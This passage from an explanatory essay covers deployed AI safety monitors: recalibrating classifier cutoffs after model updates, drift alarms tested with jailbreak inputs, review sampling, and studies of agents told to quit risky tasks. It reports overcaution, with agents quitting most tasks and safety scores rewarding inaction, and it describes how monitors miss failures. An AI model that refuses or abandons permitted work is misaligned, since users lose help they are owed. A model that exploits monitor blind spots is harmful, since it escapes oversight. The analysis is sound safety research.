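Most of the large changes came from nine comparisons that mostly involved replacing a base model with its chat version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The rate doubled or halved in only three of the nine comparisons that mostly involved updating models already trained to follow instructions. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference. A service that replaces one chat model with another probably resembles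 the second group more closely, so the 15.12% is an extreme case.

Shire and Kim fixed this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the cutoff to the score that 1% of them exceeded. In the nine comparisons with reported results, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. They needed no new labels because the prompts were already known to be harmless.

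Resetting the cutoff doesn't necessarily restore recall. For the Mistral update with the largest increase, recall was 40% before the update, 79% after it with the old cutoff, and 35% with the new one. Recall rose to 79% because the probe flagged far more prompts of both kinds, not because it had become better at telling them apart. If the stored prompts don't resemble current traffic, the new cutoff will also give a different rate in use.

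The same stored prompts can show whether an update has caused a problem. Across probes at many layers of the models, a check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores detected 92% of these cases and correctly cleared 90% of the cases without such a shift. A statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97% but cleared only 54%, because many score changes have little effect on the false-positive rate.

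### When the scores change

The incoming conversations can change even if the model doesn't. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets. For example, if 2% of reference scores and 30% of recent scores are above 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 28 percentage points.

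Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers and five kinds of changed input, such as paraphrased harmful prompts and known jailbreaks. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm first went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream of harmless prompts. The remaining tests failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With the shorter window, successful alarms came after about 40 changed prompts on average.

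Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused many more false alarms. When Leong gave one classifier a mixture that included general prompts, assistant chats, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An alarm calibrated on a narrow set of test prompts may therefore raise too many false alarms on real traffic to be of much use until it is recalibrated.

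Leong cautions that these tests measure whether scores changed, not whether accuracy fell. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores should have changed. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful prompt 0.9 and every harmless prompt 0.1. If the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 50%, the average score rises from about 0.11 to 0.5, but the classifier still makes no mistakes.

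Accuracy can also fall while the distribution of scores stays the same. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts are harmful, and the classifier gives those ten a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Later, it gives five of the harmful prompts 0.1 and five harmless ones 0.9. The distribution is unchanged, but the classifier now misses half the harmful prompts. For the same reason, the doubling of sepsis alerts during the pandemic was not enough to show whether accuracy had changed.

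After an alarm, people need to label some recent cases. A random sample is good for estimating the false-positive rate but poor for estimating recall when unsafe conversations are rare. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring and unusual conversations finds more unsafe ones, but reviewers still need some low-scoring conversations to estimate how many the monitor misses. They also have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

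### Choosing a response

Many of the responses available for AI systems have rough equivalents in ecology:

| Ecological model | AI system | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the place on the map | Refuse, or withhold the answer | The user can manage without an answer |
| Set the prediction to zero | Treat the case as unsafe | The default is usually right, or mistakes are cheap |
| Compare algorithms | Consult another model or a person | The second judge has different blind spots |
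| Sample the missing conditions | Label the case and add it to training | Someone can find the correct label |
| – | Stop the task | Stopping leaves things in a safe state |

Replacing a prediction with zero makes a new prediction that needs its own evidence, whereas masking a place leaves it without one. Zeros lowered the average error for the 760 virtual species, but a wrong zero may mean that nobody surveys the place. An AI system that labels every unfamiliar conversation "unsafe" also gives an answer it has little evidence for.

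Comparing models reveals a problem only if the models disagree, as they do at site R but not at site Q. Collecting new data is the only one of these responses that extends the training support. A few examples can be enough, as when 20 harmless Swahili conversations greatly reduced false alarms. But if the developers label only flagged cases, they learn nothing about the failures the monitor misses. In the example above, they would add the 45 flagged unsafe conversations to the training data but not the 55 missed ones. Labeling also takes time, so the system needs another response in the meantime.

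### Agents that can quit

An AI agent may have to decide partway through a task whether to continue. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions to quit make agents safer. The study gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and medical records. The requests were harmless but left out important details. Another language model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

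In one task, a user asked an agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With standard instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. When told only that it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. When told it had to quit if it needed more information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address to use.

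| Change from standard instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Agent must quit in specified risky or unclear situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The average loss in helpfulness of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that responded most. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. The average loss was smaller because several open models rarely quit and most open models became slightly more helpful.

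The safety gain alone doesn't show that the agents quit the right tasks. An agent gets the full 3 points for safety if it takes no risky action, so it can score well by doing nothing. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. If it had quit a random 72% of tasks before taking any action and handled the rest as before, its expected score would have been about 2.45.

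The helpfulness scores are better evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell by only 0.015, even though it quit most of the tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly. That is plausible, but every task was deliberately risky or ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would make agents abandon ordinary work.

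Bonagiri and colleagues also acknowledge that quitting is a crude response. In the Bitcoin task, the agent could instead ask a clarifying question and then finish the work.

### Asking for help

A person can help only if they pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop looking closely at what they approve after many permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests.

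Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, because most requests are probably harmless. In the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 99.6% of flags, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.6% of the time, so the share of flags dismissed can't distinguish the two. Adding known unsafe cases to the queue would show whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic reports that its automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and has made automated review the default on several plans.

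Asking for help can also come with a mathematical guarantee, under strong assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can either act or ask a mentor what to do in each of many rounds. It aims to maximize its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. If each round is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is only 37%.

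They prove that, in general, an agent that asks about a steadily shrinking share of decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, so that the mentor's answer in one gives no information about the right action in the others. The agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

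The guarantee requires three main assumptions:

- **Similar cases have similar answers.** Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *y* on input *x*, and let π(*x*) be the mentor's action. Using the mentor's answer from another input *x′* can change that chance by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the inputs: |μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖.
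- **The agent can learn the mentor's policy.** The policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory of online learning.
- **The mentor is available and follows a fixed policy.** The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe.

Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of decisions grows. The agent tracks which candidate policies best match the mentor's answers and chooses an action from one of them. It then measures the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if that distance exceeds a cutoff. This check is better than the dissimilarity index in one respect, because it doesn't count a nearby case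 with a different answer as support.

The share of decisions on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly, however. If we ignore constants and a logarithmic factor, the upper limit on that share is proportional to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* the number of input variables. A millionfold increase in *T* cuts the limit by about 75% with two variables, 15% with 20, and only 0.1% with 4,096, the length of the representations discussed earlier. The agent may ask less often than this limit allows, but the theorem guarantees little when distance is measured in raw activations.

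Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to identify which representation satisfies the assumption about similar cases. But it needs a distance that is large when the right action may have changed, and the CoinRun detectors didn't provide one.

### When caution causes harm

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation before continuing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in these requests. The backlog sometimes delayed responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic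 jams.

Requests for help often arrive together because many copies of a model encounter the same novel event. Each request may be sensible, but staff may be unable to answer them all at once. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receive 50. If an outage raises this to 300 an hour, there are 400 unanswered requests after two hours, and a new one has to wait four hours. Staffing based on the average number of warnings would therefore be too low during an outage.

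Stopping in the middle of a task can also be dangerous. If an agent moving a customer's records to a new database deletes the old copies and quits before finishing, it leaves things worse than if it had finished or never started. The safety score in Bonagiri and colleagues' test covers only risks from actions the agents take. The simulated tools included an emergency dispatch system, so an agent that abandoned an emergency call without acting would still get full marks for safety.

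Which choice is more cautious depends on how much harm acting and waiting could each cause. Suppose a wrong action would cause 100 units of harm, and asking for help always prevents it. If asking causes 1 unit of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong action is above 1%. If a backlog raises the harm from asking to 10 units, the chance has to exceed 10%. A novelty score doesn't provide that probability, so developers have to estimate it from labeled cases or choose a default without knowing it.

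The same choice arises in mapping where a species could grow. For an invasive tree such as privet, marking an unfamiliar climate "unsuitable" could leave a new invasion undetected, so the safer default may be to keep surveying. If a forester wants to plant a timber species there, the same label might prevent an expensive failure.
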